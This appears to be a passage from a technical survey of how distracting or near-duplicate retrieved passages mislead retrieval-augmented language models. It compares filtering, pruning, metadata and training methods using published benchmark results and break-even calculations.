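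Hu and colleagues also use "distraction" broadly, as their examples for the Grammy question show. A page from before February 2024 lists Ghenea as tied with another engineer on four wins, which was true at the time. Another page correctly lists Taylor Swift as having the most wins among artists. That page is a distractor in the sense used so far, because it answers a narrower question. A third, unreliable page falsely credits someone else with six wins.

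Hu and colleagues cite an earlier study with the opposite result, in which reasoning models did as well with noisy results as with gold evidence alone. They suggest that fast-changing facts are harder because old and new versions remain online together. They also describe NoisyBench as a weak test because it lowers scores on SealQA by only about 1%. That is roughly true of Gemini-2.5-Pro, but the other six models lost between 5 and 23 points.

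### Near-identical records

Company archives also hold old and new versions of the same document. A bank's annual reports have the same headings and line items every year, and only the figures and dates change, so the 2022 report closely matches a question about 2023 revenue without containing the answer. In *FinRank*, Mansouri, Saad and colleagues (2026) note that similar facts recur in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) across sections, reporting periods and comparable firms.

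The AI company Seekr tested this on two models from 2024, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, using 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements (reported in Sugue, 2026, *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*).

| Documents in the prompt | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| The correct statement only | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
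| Results of a search of all statements (answered questions only) | 37.1% | 30.4% |

With other years' statements added, Llama answered eight fewer questions correctly and Qwen four fewer. Chance could explain Qwen's drop. If four answers changed from right to wrong and none changed the other way, a split that uneven would happen by chance about one time in eight. On the same assumption, Llama's drop of eight would happen less than one time in 100. The added statements also made the prompts longer, and Sugue's article mentions no control with unrelated documents of the same length. Seekr sells AI products to businesses, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

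The largest drop came when the models had to rely on search, and Seekr attributes most of it to the retriever selecting the wrong record. This agrees with the foil experiments of Fayyaz and colleagues, in which distractors did most of their harm by replacing the right document. An embedding retriever has little basis for telling apart two statements that differ only in the year and the figures.

In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler version of the same mistake. They gave six open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, a true statement that differed from the question in only one respect, such as the year, the place or the person. If the question asked for California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015, the statement might give the wage on the same date in 2016. They looked only at questions that each model answered correctly without any text.

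When the prompt contained only the misleading statement, the models switched to its answer in 29.3% of cases. When it also contained the correct statement, they did so in only 0.9%. False statements made them switch much more often, in 75.4% of cases alone and 21.0% alongside the correct statement. When Wang and colleagues asked whether a true statement applied to the question, the models recognised only 62.4% of the mismatches. Even when they recognised one, they chose the statement's answer 20.3% of the time if it was the only statement in the prompt.

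The figure of 0.9% is much lower than the losses in Seekr's test, but Wang and colleagues' test was much easier. The models already knew the answers, the questions were multiple choice, and each statement was short and named its year or place. In a financial statement, the year may be at the top of a column and the figure 30 lines below it.

Nandula's results suggest that this layout matters. The ten models in the main comparison gave 944 confident but wrong answers. In 57% of them, the model had the right digits but the wrong unit or scale, and in another 30% it took a figure from the wrong period or column of the right line. One question was about Bank of America's net change in derivatives over the nine months to September 30, 2025, which was 3,145. The line in the filing has four figures: (1,496), 636, (2,874) and 3,145. Qwen3.5-9B quoted the line correctly but answered −2,874.

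In such cases, the distractor is inside the gold passage, so a retriever can't avoid it, and a filter that removes whole passages would remove the answer too. The models were also less accurate on questions about the previous period (about 67% on average) than on those about the current one (79%), although the figures for both periods usually appear in the same table. An AI assistant carried out the quality checks on this dataset, and Nandula didn't independently verify the full sample.

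Similar documents don't always cause large losses. In the whole-document test by Luo and colleagues, topic similarity had only a small effect, about as large as that of file format. With only the source document in the prompt, gpt-5-mini scored 4.1 points higher when it read page images than when it read extracted text. The other documents in that test covered similar subjects but weren't other years' versions of the same record.

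### Questions about source code

Software projects also contain many near matches, such as functions with similar names or several classes that handle the same kind of data. In *Beyond Code Snippets*, Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,318 questions developers had asked on Stack Overflow about 134 Java projects. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both from 2024, on 482 of the questions.

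Accuracy was about 58% without retrieval and about 64% with the best retrieval method, which followed connections between parts of the code, such as one function calling another. Distractors could be one reason the gain was so small, but Alebachew and colleagues didn't vary how many misleading files the models received.

Memorization makes these results even harder to interpret. High scores often came from answers that reproduced a Stack Overflow post word for word, and both models did worse on questions posted after their training data ended. A model that reproduces a memorized answer may ignore the retrieved files, including the distracting ones. Tests on well-known public projects could therefore underestimate how much distractors affect answers about a company's private code, which was not in the model's training data.

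### Systems in daily use

All of these results come from benchmarks, not from records of real users' questions and a product's answers. The closest evidence comes from tests of commercial models with web search. According to *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, a news summary of one such test, 38.8% of errors came from failed retrieval and 32.7% came from sources that were on the right topic but had the wrong details for the question. If that classification is right, distractors cause errors nearly as often as failed searches do, though a wrong answer that appears with a misleading source wasn't necessarily caused by it.

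Different faults can look the same to a user. Pagadala and colleagues describe an employee who asks an assistant to recheck a refund rule after a wrong answer. The assistant might find the right policy but never open it, read it but repeat its earlier answer, or keep searching until it has to stop. Someone investigating the error would need a record of every passage the model received, but many products show users only the few sources they cite.

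With such a record, an engineer could remove the suspected distractor and run the question again. The engineer would need to do this several times, because the answer can vary by chance, and then repeat the test with an unrelated passage of the same length in the distractor's place. The test can still miss a distractor. For example, if two passages both give Robert Todd Lincoln's birthday, removing only one may not change the wrong answer.

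The correct answer can also change between when a question is asked and when it is investigated. When Hu and colleagues checked the reference answers in their datasets, 86% of the errors they found were due to changing facts or web pages. A company with a stable document collection could avoid most of this problem by saving a copy of the documents with each logged question. A system that searches the live web would have to save every page it read.

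These tests also don't cover the newest models. Wang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to check their questions, but tested only smaller open models. Of the models tested directly for distraction here, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro are the most capable, and both failed some questions that they could answer from the gold documents alone.

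## Trials of filters applied before generation

A filter between the search and the generator is meant to keep distractors out of the prompt. When Hu and colleagues reran failed questions, they could remove the distractors without error because they knew which documents were gold. A filter has to estimate which documents are gold, so it will sometimes remove one that contains the answer.

### How often a filter can afford to lose the answer

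In the experiments of Amiraz and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B answered 80.6% of questions correctly with only the gold passage and 73.9% with a hard distractor beside it. Suppose it would answer 25% correctly with neither. If a filter always removes the distractor but also drops the gold passage with probability *f*, accuracy is

Acc(*f*) = (1 − *f*) · 80.6% + *f* · 25%

Removing the distractor adds 6.7 points (80.6 − 73.9), while losing the gold passage subtracts 55.6 (80.6 − 25). The filter therefore beats 73.9% only if *f*, the share of questions on which it loses the gold passage, is below 6.7 / 55.6, or about 12%.

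The limit moves a lot with the assumptions.

| Situation | Highest tolerable rate of dropping the gold passage |
|---|---|
| The filter removes every hard distractor | 12% |
| The filter removes half of the hard distractors | 6% |
| The model can't answer any question without the passage | 8% |
| The distractor is weak (80.1% accuracy beside the gold passage) | 1% |

These figures assume that the search found exactly one passage with the answer. A filter can discard such passages more often and still improve accuracy if other passages repeat the answer, or if the search often fails, since a failed search leaves no answer to discard. If the gold passage is missing for 30% of questions, and removing the distractor on those questions raises accuracy from 15% to 25% because the model answers from memory, the limit rises from 12% to about 20%.

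### Cutting the list by rank or by score

The two simplest filters in *RAGSmith* (2025), a framework for comparing RAG designs, keep either the *k* highest-scoring passages or every passage whose score exceeds a threshold. Lowering *k* takes no extra computation and often helps a little. *Distilling a Small Utility-Based Passage Selector to Enhance Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reranked 100 search results and gave the generator between 5 and 100 of them. On Natural Questions, cutting the number of passages from 100 to 5 raised Llama-3.1-8B's exact-match score from 45.6% to 48.0% with the embedding retriever BGE, and from 38.4% to 45.3% with BM25. Qwen2.5-7B gained only 1.3 points with BGE and 2.6 with BM25. Some of these gains may come from shorter prompts and answers.

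A fixed *k* keeps the same number of passages for every question, regardless of how many the question needs. It also keeps the top-ranked passages, and reranking tends to leave the more distracting ones among them.

A threshold lets the number of passages kept vary between questions, but then a score has to mean the same thing for every question. Scores are calibrated if, say, 70% of the passages with a score of 0.7 are relevant. Good rankers often aren't calibrated, because ranking uses only the order of the scores. In *System One Models Are Not Better Rerankers*, Dinzinger, Ghosh Dastidar and Granitzer (2026) took 100 BM25 results per question and kept every passage with a score of at least 0.5. They evaluated the kept passages by F1, which combines precision and recall.

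| Reranker | Passages kept, out of 100 | F1 at 0.5 | F1 lost compared with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B | 58.4 | 31.8 | 14.9 |
| Set-Encoder-large | 52.2 | 31.6 | 21.1 |
| Prism-4B | 23.1 | 51.0 | 2.8 |
| Dinzinger and colleagues' own 27B reranker | 7.9 | 48.3 | 5.9 |

Set-Encoder-large and Prism-4B ranked passages about equally well, but the same cutoff kept more than twice as many passages with Set-Encoder-large as with Prism-4B. Swapping one reranker for another without adjusting the cutoff may therefore produce a very different filter.

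Calibrating on the wrong collection can be worse than not calibrating. Dinzinger and colleagues rescaled the rerankers' scores on MS MARCO, which has about one marked passage per question, then applied them to the TREC Deep Learning questions, which have many more. The new scores were far too low, and F1 at the 0.5 cutoff fell to 8.1 or less. *Semantic Entanglement in Vector-Based Retrieval* (2026) uses a similarity threshold of 0.72 for healthcare policy documents and likewise says that collections with a different vocabulary need their own calibration.

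A threshold low enough to keep most helpful passages may remove almost nothing. Knight, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval*, studied an assistant that answers questions about old conversations. The assistant always receives short summaries and can add chunks of the original text, mostly up to about 8,000 tokens each. The researchers labelled a chunk as helpful if adding it alone corrected an answer that Qwen3-14B had got wrong from the summaries. They then set a BM25 cutoff meant to discard at most about a tenth of the helpful chunks.

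A few helpful chunks had very low scores, so the cutoff had to be low too, and it rejected only 96 of 1,192 chunks. The prompt had room for only about four chunks per question, and nearly all the rejected ones would have been left out anyway. The filter changed one prompt out of 75 and cut input tokens by 0.1%. The model answered the same 50 questions correctly with and without the filter.

Stricter cutoffs used fewer tokens. One version used 26% fewer and got 52 questions right. It gained five correct answers and lost three, a difference well within chance. Another used 49% fewer tokens but got only 39 or 40 right (the grading left one answer unresolved). With nearly the same reduction, an embedding-based cutoff got 45 or 46 right. Most of the stricter settings that Knight and colleagues report in detail lost correct answers.

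### Checking for support, and searching again

Entailment models test whether a passage supports an answer more directly than similarity scores do. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) discarded retrieved passages that didn't entail a question paired with its answer. This stopped retrieval from lowering accuracy, but it also discarded relevant passages. Because the test requires an answer, a live system has to draft one before it can filter.

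How many good passages does such a filter lose? In the comparison by Joren and colleagues described earlier, an entailment model missed 27% of the sufficient contexts even though it had the reference answer. That is more than twice the 12% limit. Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 6.5% without a reference answer, which is within the limit. (The rates for single passages could differ.)

Corrective retrieval looks for better text when the first results seem poor. An early example is Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation (CRAG, 2024), which Won and colleagues list among systems that add a small module to assess or filter the evidence. *DynaRAG* (2026) uses a simple version. A reranker scores the cleaned-up web results, and if the highest score is below a threshold, the system calls an outside data service instead. The threshold is the value that best separated sufficient from insufficient results in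 tuning, though the best value may vary by domain, according to the paper.

This method is weak against distractors. The page about Funimation's *One Piece* episodes would probably get a high score, and a single high score prevents the second search.

Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, tried the bluntest filter, which drops all the retrieved text if it seems unlikely to help. They define the gain from retrieval as

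Gain = log [ (*Q*(answer with passages) + ε) / (*Q*(answer without passages) + ε) ]

where *Q* scores an answer's similarity to the reference and ε is a tiny constant that avoids division by zero. With Falcon3-10B and BM25, more than 30% of the questions in HotpotQA, a set that requires facts from several pages, had a negative gain. That sounds alarming, but the scores are continuous and most gains were near zero, so many of these "losses" may be slight changes in wording.

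Statistics of the question alone didn't predict the gain from retrieval. The best predictions came from a model that used both the passages and the generated answers, which requires generating the answers before choosing between them. A probe of the generator's internal state before it answered came much closer to this accuracy than methods that used only the search results. Deciding for each question whether to use retrieval gave better answers than always using it.

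### Asking a language model about each passage, or all of them

A language model can read a passage and judge whether it helps answer the question. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways to do this in their study of model-specific utility. In pointwise selection, the model judges each of the top 20 passages separately. In listwise selection, it sees all 20 together and picks the useful ones. With both methods, the model also gets a draft answer it wrote from the 20 passages, because earlier work had found that this improves the judgments.

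The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy with all 20 passages and with the passages it selected. The table separates questions the model could answer without retrieval from those it couldn't.

| Dataset | Couldn't answer unaided: all 20 / pointwise / listwise | Could answer unaided: all 20 / pointwise / listwise |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 49.3% / 46.4% / 49.8% | 86.2% / 85.7% / 85.0% |
| TriviaQA | 77.6% / 76.0% / 78.8% | 94.5% / 95.3% / 94.1% |
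| MS MARCO | 34.7% / 31.4% / 34.4% | 80.7% / 77.1% / 78.7% |
| HotpotQA | 28.7% / 26.8% / 30.2% | 85.3% / 87.9% / 86.2% |
| 2WikiQA | 23.7% / 17.4% / 28.4% | 70.6% / 78.3% / 72.8% |
| FEVER | 77.3% / 60.7% / 78.0% | 96.0% / 95.7% / 96.0% |

Pointwise selection lowered accuracy on every dataset for questions the model couldn't answer without the passages. On 2WikiQA, whose questions combine facts from several passages, accuracy fell by 6.3 points on these questions but rose by 7.7 on those the model could answer unaided. This suggests the filter removed too much, since removing text hurts the model when it needs that text and helps when it already knows the answer.

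Judging passages separately can fail on questions like the one about Kentucky. Nothing in the passage giving the location of Sinking Spring Farm connects it with Lincoln, but a filter that also receives the passage about his birth can keep both. Zhang and colleagues note in *Beyond Relevance* that a document can be redundant alongside some passages and supply a missing step alongside others.

Pointwise selection also lost accuracy on Natural Questions, so combined answers can't be the whole explanation. The instructions were unusually strict because they required the model to reject information it had already learned. An ordinary filter that checks whether a passage answers the question might discard less.

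Listwise selection raised average accuracy across all six datasets only slightly, from 59.9% to 61.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 58.6% to 59.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Part of this gain may come from the shorter prompt. On Natural Questions, Llama scored 58.1% with all 20 passages, 59.0% with the passages it selected and 60.2% with passages selected by Qwen3-14B. Its upper bound was much higher, at 76.2%, measured with the passages that actually corrected its answers.

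In listwise selection, the models tended to select some passages even when none of the 20 was useful. This failure is typical of the method and is a serious problem for filtering out distractors.

The wording of the instruction also affects calibration. Dinzinger and colleagues asked models "Does document {doc} answer the query?", then repeated the test with a looser question that also accepted passages with information that "directly addresses" the query. The order of the passages hardly changed, but the probabilities did. Qwen3-8B's average calibration error rose from 0.231 with the strict question to 0.383 with the loose one. For Jev, a commercial model sold for its calibrated yes-or-no decisions, it rose from 0.075 to 0.224. A filter with a fixed cutoff should therefore check whether a passage answers the query, not whether it is relevant, and should be recalibrated after any change to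 the prompt.

A judge model needs one call per passage, or one call with a long prompt. A smaller model trained for reranking is often a better use of compute. At the 0.5 cutoff, the reranker Prism-4B selected a better set of passages than the general-purpose Qwen3.5-9B (F1 of 51.0 against 46.5). The result reversed at 27 billion parameters, where Qwen3.8-27B without reranking training scored 54.1 and a reranker built on it scored 48.3. These scores measure only the choice of passages, not the answers written from them.

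### Selectors trained on usefulness

Developers can train a small model to imitate a large model's choices, so that they don't have to run the large one for every question. The 2025 study with the reranked lists trained UtilityQwen, a selector with 1.7 billion parameters, this way. For each of about 100,000 MS MARCO questions, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model read 20 passages, wrote a draft answer and listed the useful passages. UtilityQwen learned to produce both the draft and the list.

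In use, the selector works through 100 search results in overlapping windows of 20. It starts at the top, because the draft answer depends on good passages, and carries up to ten of its choices into the next window. This order can reinforce an error in the draft. If the top results are about Robert Todd Lincoln, the draft may give August 1, 1843, and the selector may then choose passages that support that date.

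The study also trained a reranker of the same size from the same teacher, which makes the comparison unusually fair. The table gives exact-match scores with BGE as the retriever. The fixed *k* is the best of eight values, chosen after the results were known.

| Generator and dataset | Best fixed *k* | Score with that *k* | Score with the selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 5 | 48.0% | 49.3% |
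| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 10 | 48.1% | 48.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 5 | 38.4% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 40 | 42.5% | 43.6% |

On Natural Questions, the selector had no statistically significant advantage over a well-chosen *k*, even with Llama, where it gained 1.3 points. On HotpotQA, it made significant gains of 1.1 to 3.2 points. So the extra model seems worthwhile mainly when the answer is spread over several passages, or when there are no labelled questions for tuning *k*.

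UtilityQwen learned from its teacher's judgments of usefulness, not from measured changes in the generator's answers. *Rethinking the Reranker* (2026) describes a selector trained on the generator's actual successes. For each candidate training question, the selector proposes eight sets of evidence, and the generator answers ten times from each. Training keeps only questions where average accuracy is between 25% and 85% and accuracy differs noticeably between sets, because the others provide little information about which evidence matters. This requires 80 generated answers per candidate question before training starts. The selector may also need retraining when the generator changes, because utility transferred poorly between models in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

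### Sieve and Sage

Won and colleagues designed *Sieve and Sage*, from September 2026, specifically for what they call distracted document sets. The "Sieve" is a small classifier with 149 million parameters, built on Longformer, a model for long texts. The "Sage" is Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned to answer from documents or to output "unanswerable". They work in sequence:

1. The Sieve reads the question and all five retrieved documents together and estimates the probability that the set is distracted.
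2. If the probability is 0.5 or more, the system refuses to answer and never calls the larger model.
3. Otherwise, the Sage reads the documents and either answers or abstains.

By default, the Sieve rejects the whole set. An optional step instead removes only the offending document. It takes out each of the five documents in turn, runs the Sieve on the other four, and passes the cleaned set to the Sage. This is practical because the Sieve needs about a fourteenth of the Sage's computation.

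Won and colleagues trained the Sieve on only 418 clean sets and 396 sets with a contradictory document, in which a language model had replaced the right answer with a wrong one. They then tested it on the three types of document described earlier (contradictions, negations and "adversarial" changes of subject). In one example, the question is where Iowa State's football coach came from, and the adversarial sentence is about a player at Minnesota State who came from Lincoln, Nebraska.

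Won and colleagues classify an ordinary document as "unanswerable" if it lacks the answer and doesn't contradict it, like the sentence about Robert. They assume that such documents don't mislead the system, and they allow any number of them in a clean set. The Sieve therefore learned in training to let most ordinary distractors through. Adversarial documents, the type closest to an ordinary distractor, did little harm in the two larger samples. Replacing one document with an adversarial one lowered an untrained Llama's accuracy from 32.4% to 30.0% on one set of Wikipedia questions and from 24.2% to 22.4% on another.

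The main result is a gain of up to 69.4 points in "system accuracy" over the untrained model. Every distracted set contains a document with the answer, but this measure counts only a refusal as correct for those sets, so a model that ignores the distractor and answers correctly is marked wrong. On the dataset with the 69.4-point gain, 126 of the 226 sets were distracted, so a model that never refused those sets could score at most 44%.

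A fairer comparison is with the Llama model that Won and colleagues fine-tuned to refuse noisy sets by itself, without a Sieve.

| Dataset | Fine-tuned Llama alone | Sieve and Sage |
|---|---|---|
| NQ-google | 66.4% | 79.6% |
| NQ-wiki | 79.2% | 63.8% |
| WebQ | 74.6% | 57.8% |
| RealtimeQA | 53.5% | 80.2% |
| RAG-Bench | 39.7% | 36.8% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 48.9% | 68.2% |
| BioASQ (biology) | 42.8% | 42.8% |
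| AstroQA (astronomy) | 55.0% | 63.0% |

The Sieve helped on four datasets, made no difference on one and hurt on three. On NQ-wiki, the share of answerable questions that the system attempted also fell, from 93.8% to 81.0%. The two-stage system was faster than the fine-tuned Llama on all eight datasets. On NQ-google, it took 380 milliseconds per question, compared with 673 for Llama.

Among the sets that the Sieve flagged, the optional removal step raised accuracy from 24.7% to 86.7% on 113 NQ-google examples and from 38.0% to 94.3% on 71 RealtimeQA examples. The baseline is the system's refusal, and it is unclear how a refusal can be 24.7% accurate. Without a comparison to the answers the Sage would have given with all five documents in the prompt, the gain could come partly from letting the Sage answer at all. Removing one document at a time may also fail when two documents share the same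 error, because the remaining four would still include at least one of them.

The classifier is also sensitive to changes from its training conditions. Both parts were trained on five documents per question, and with three or seven, system accuracy on NQ-google fell from 79.6% to about 66%. For scientific and medical abstracts, the Sieve needed up to 200 labelled examples from the new field. Won and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated documents don't capture all the noise of real searches.

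### Removing sentences instead of passages

Some filters remove only parts of a passage, which could help when the distractor is inside the gold passage, as in the financial tables described earlier. Tang and colleagues describe two early examples. FilCo learns to keep the sentences that help generation, and RECOMP compresses the retrieved text into a summary. A summary saves many tokens, but the generator then depends on the summariser not to mix up details such as Abraham's and Robert's dates.

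Provence, from 2025, adds pruning to a reranker. *XProvence* (2026), which presents a multilingual version, describes the design. Besides giving the passage a relevance score, Provence classifies each of its tokens as worth keeping or not. A language model supplies the training labels. The training loss has one term for these keep-or-drop decisions and another that penalises changes to the original relevance scores, to preserve the model's ranking ability.

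In a system that already uses a reranker, pruning adds almost no computation because the same pass produces both outputs. Reading the whole passage at once also helps when sentences refer to each other, as in "Abraham Lincoln was the sixteenth president. He was born on February 12, 1809." A pruner that scores each sentence alone can't link "He" to Lincoln, but Provence can use the first sentence to identify the second as relevant.

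Pruning a passage may leave the remaining text ambiguous. If the filter keeps only "He was born on February 12, 1809" and the next passage in the prompt is about Robert, the prompt gives little indication of whose birthday this is. Similarly, a row of figures from a table is useless without the heading that gives the year.

One remedy is to keep the text that a selected piece depends on. *Rethinking Retrieval in the Long-Context Era* (2026) arranges a document as a tree, with sections above paragraphs, and selects a set of nodes *S*(*q*) for the question by meaning and by shared words. It then adds every node above a selected one:

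*R*(*q*) = *S*(*q*) ∪ ⋃ Anc(*n*), for all *n* in *S*(*q*)

Anc(*n*) is the set of ancestors of node *n*. Each ancestor contributes only its own text, so a paragraph on Lincoln's birth comes with the headings above it but not the neighbouring paragraph about his sons. *RAGSmith* includes a cruder method that adds the passages immediately before and after each retrieved one, which restores the missing context but may also bring back the distractor.

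Newer pruners mostly offer gains in efficiency. *EnComp* (Do, Tran and colleagues, 2026) trains a small encoder to estimate how much each sentence contributes to the answer, using counterfactual signals (roughly, what changes if the sentence is missing). The encoder reads the full context once and scores all the sentences together. Its accuracy was comparable to that of the strongest competing method, with 3.7 times less peak memory and almost three times less delay. Because the gain was in efficiency rather than accuracy, the result is only weak evidence on whether pruning protects a generator from distractors.

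### Filtering by date or version

All of these filters score text by its meaning, so they would be poor at separating near-identical records such as a bank's 2022 and 2023 reports. Metadata (labels stored with a document, such as its year, version or company) can separate them exactly. If someone asks about 2023 revenue, the system can restrict the search to reports labelled 2023 before it compares any text.

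The case for filtering by a label such as the year is strong in principle, but the evidence is indirect. In Seekr's test on Treasury statements, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy was 95.0% when it was given only the right statement, but 37.1% (on the questions it attempted) after a search of all statements. A year label that always picked out the right statement would raise accuracy after a search to close to 95%.

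A wrong label, however, always removes the answer. Llama scored 85.0% when the prompt held the right statement along with other years' statements. If it can't answer without the right statement, a filter applied to those prompts stops improving accuracy once it picks the wrong year for about 10.5% of questions. Compared with the unfiltered search, the filter can make far more errors before it stops helping. It could pick the wrong year if a question says "last year", a company's financial year doesn't match the calendar, or a corrected report replaces earlier figures. Even a correct label leaves some figures from other years in the prompt, because the 2023 report usually prints the 2022 figures beside the new ones. A cautious design would use the label to raise a document's rank when the year in the question is uncertain, and exclude documents only when the year is explicit.

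### Whether strong generators still need a filter

The trials above used generators with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the gains were already small for the largest of them. With listwise selection, Qwen3-32B answered 46.9% of the MS MARCO questions correctly, compared with 47.6% when it read all 20 passages. On Natural Questions, it scored 62.8% and 63.3% with passages chosen by two smaller models, and 64.1% with all 20. Similarly, *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG* (2026) cites a finding that some specially designed methods for training generators help modern models less.

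None of these trials tested a filter with a frontier model from 2026, but the break-even calculation gives a rough idea of how well such a filter would have to perform. Luo and colleagues tested recent commercial models with a source document alone and with four distracting documents added. Assuming the models couldn't answer without the source document, the break-even limits are as follows.

| Model | Source document only | Four distractors added | Highest tolerable rate of dropping the source |
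|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3% | 70.7% | 7% |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4% | 68.2% | 8% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3% | 72.6% | 1% |

For gemini-3.5-flash, almost any filter would do more harm than good on these documents. For the other two models, a filter would have to be about as reliable as Gemini 1.5 Pro was in Joren and colleagues' test just to break even. By contrast, a perfect filter would help with the fast-changing questions of Hu and colleagues, because distraction was the main cause of the GPT-5.4 failures they examined. However, it may be hard to build a filter that recognises a page as outdated if it was correct two years ago.

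Developers can work out how often a filter can drop the answer before it does more harm than good by measuring their own system's accuracy with the answer-bearing passage alone, with typical search results added, and with no passages. Measuring how often the filter actually drops the answer takes more test questions than people tend to use. If a filter loses the answer on 8 of 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 4% to 15%, so the filter could be either useful or harmful.

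## Trials of prompting, training and abstention in the generator

The alternative to filtering is to leave the distractors in the prompt and make the generator better at resisting them. This can't remove the answer by mistake, and it could help even when the distractor is inside the gold passage. But developers have to decide whether the model should answer from memory or decline when no passage contains the answer, and training it to do one tends to make it worse at the other.

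### Instructions and notes

The simplest remedy is to add a line to the prompt telling the model to ignore passages that don't answer the question. Chain-of-Note, a more elaborate method that Yu and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the model write a short note on each passage before it answers. For the Lincoln question, one note might read "gives the birth date of Lincoln's son, not Lincoln".

Notes require extra output for every passage, and a correct note doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In tests by Wang and colleagues, models sometimes chose the answer given in a statement even after correctly identifying that the statement didn't apply to the question.

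*Lost in the Noise* tested a prompting method on its benchmark, NoisyBench, and concluded that prompting fails to improve robustness. With hard negatives, the method raised Qwen3-4B's average only from 24.6 to 25.0. But that average is a harmonic mean over 11 datasets, only three of which are about RAG. On those three, prompting raised Qwen3-30B's arithmetic mean from 48.3 to 52.8, with gains on each. Qwen3-4B gained about 1 point, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost about 1. The method was also designed to help models find and use text in a large collection, so this isn't a direct test of telling a model to ignore distractors.

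A strict instruction can cause needless refusals, as seems to have happened with Llama-2 in the experiments of Cuconasu and colleagues. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested a prompt from another benchmark that tells models to answer only from the passages, and models declined many questions they should have answered.

### Fine-tuning on distractors

Fine-tuning can expose a model to distracting passages. An early example is RetRobust, the method by Yoran and colleagues whose results with hard negatives appeared earlier. According to Jin and colleagues, it paired each training question with one passage, which was either relevant or not.

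Jin and colleagues extended this to long prompts. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Gemini 1.0 Pro to give the correct answer after reading a list of search results. On nine datasets that weren't used in training, the fine-tuned models beat the ordinary chat versions, and their accuracy generally fell less as the number of passages grew. Models did better still when trained to write a paragraph identifying the relevant passages before answering. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the training examples for this step, so some of the gain may come from imitating a stronger model.

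The comparison with the chat versions doesn't isolate the effect of training with distractors, because fine-tuning also teaches a model to give short answers in the format the datasets use. Jin and colleagues included a control model fine-tuned on questions and answers without passages, but they also tested it without passages, so its lower scores are partly due to the lack of retrieval.

The retriever used to produce the training data also mattered. A model trained on BM25's results handled Contriever's results better than BGE's, while one trained on E5's results did better with BGE's. Training on a mixture of BM25 and E5 results worked best with all four retrievers. A developer who trains on one retriever's results and later switches to another may lose some of the benefit.

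Amiraz and colleagues tested whether harder distractors make better training data. They built three training sets from 800 questions in Natural Questions, each with five passages. The first set used ordinary search results, and the second used reranked results. The third, called "Hard", used the most distracting passages they could retrieve or have Claude write. Half of the Hard prompts had one passage containing the answer and four distractors, and the other half had five distractors. The model's target was always the correct answer, even when no passage contained it.

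The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy before training, after training on reranked results, and after training on the Hard set.

| Dataset | No passage has the answer: untrained / reranked / Hard | A passage has the answer: untrained / reranked / Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 12.8% / 19.9% / 32.0% | 56.7% / 63.2% / 59.8% |
| PopQA | 8.7% / 18.0% / 21.6% | 61.3% / 75.1% / 71.2% |
| TriviaQA | 39.8% / 58.4% / 68.9% | 86.4% / 87.5% / 87.0% |
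| WebQuestions | 19.0% / 30.4% / 36.8% | 53.8% / 59.6% / 59.7% |

Most of the benefit of Hard training came on prompts without the answer. On Natural Questions, it raised accuracy on these prompts from 12.8% to 32.0%. This is close to the closed-book accuracy that Zhang and colleagues measured for the model on a different sample. The model seems to have learned to ignore the passages and answer from memory.

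On Natural Questions, Hard training scored 12.1 points higher than training on reranked results when the answer was missing from the passages, but 3.4 points lower when it was present. Which training set is better therefore depends on how often the search fails. Hard training is better overall on Natural Questions if the answer is missing for more than 3.4 / (12.1 + 3.4), or about 22%, of questions. The break-even point is about 5% on TriviaQA and 52% on PopQA.

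The experiment doesn't show that harder distractors caused the gain, because the Hard set also had more prompts whose passages lacked the answer. The published accuracies imply that the answer was missing from about 37% of the Natural Questions test prompts. A third of these prompts were built like the Hard set, where the share is 50%, so the share for the other two kinds must be about 31%. If the training sets had similar shares, the Hard set gave the model considerably more practice at answering from memory. A fairer comparison would keep the share of prompts without the answer the same and vary only how distracting the passages are.

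### Rewarding the model for finding the right text

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely. The usual reward depends only on the final answer, so it is the same whether the model found Lincoln's birthday in the biography, remembered it, or guessed correctly after being misled by several passages.

*Lost in the Noise* adds a second reward, the Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE). While reasoning, the model copies or paraphrases the helpful information between two markers. A judge model compares the marked text with a reference text and gives a yes-or-no reward. The training data must therefore include this reference text, which the researchers had a language model write. For the Lincoln question, the model would earn the reward for quoting the biography but not for quoting the passage about Robert.

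On NoisyBench with hard negatives, training Qwen3-4B with the final-answer reward alone raised its average score from 24.6 to 31.5, and adding RARE raised it to 33.4. RARE also reduced the share of reasoning that followed a distractor during training. The paper reports that adding RARE consistently beat the final-answer reward alone, but this is true only of the averages across all 11 datasets. The next table gives the ordinary average of the three RAG datasets with hard negatives.

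| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Final-answer reward | Final-answer reward and RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5 | 18.4 | 27.4 | 29.7 |
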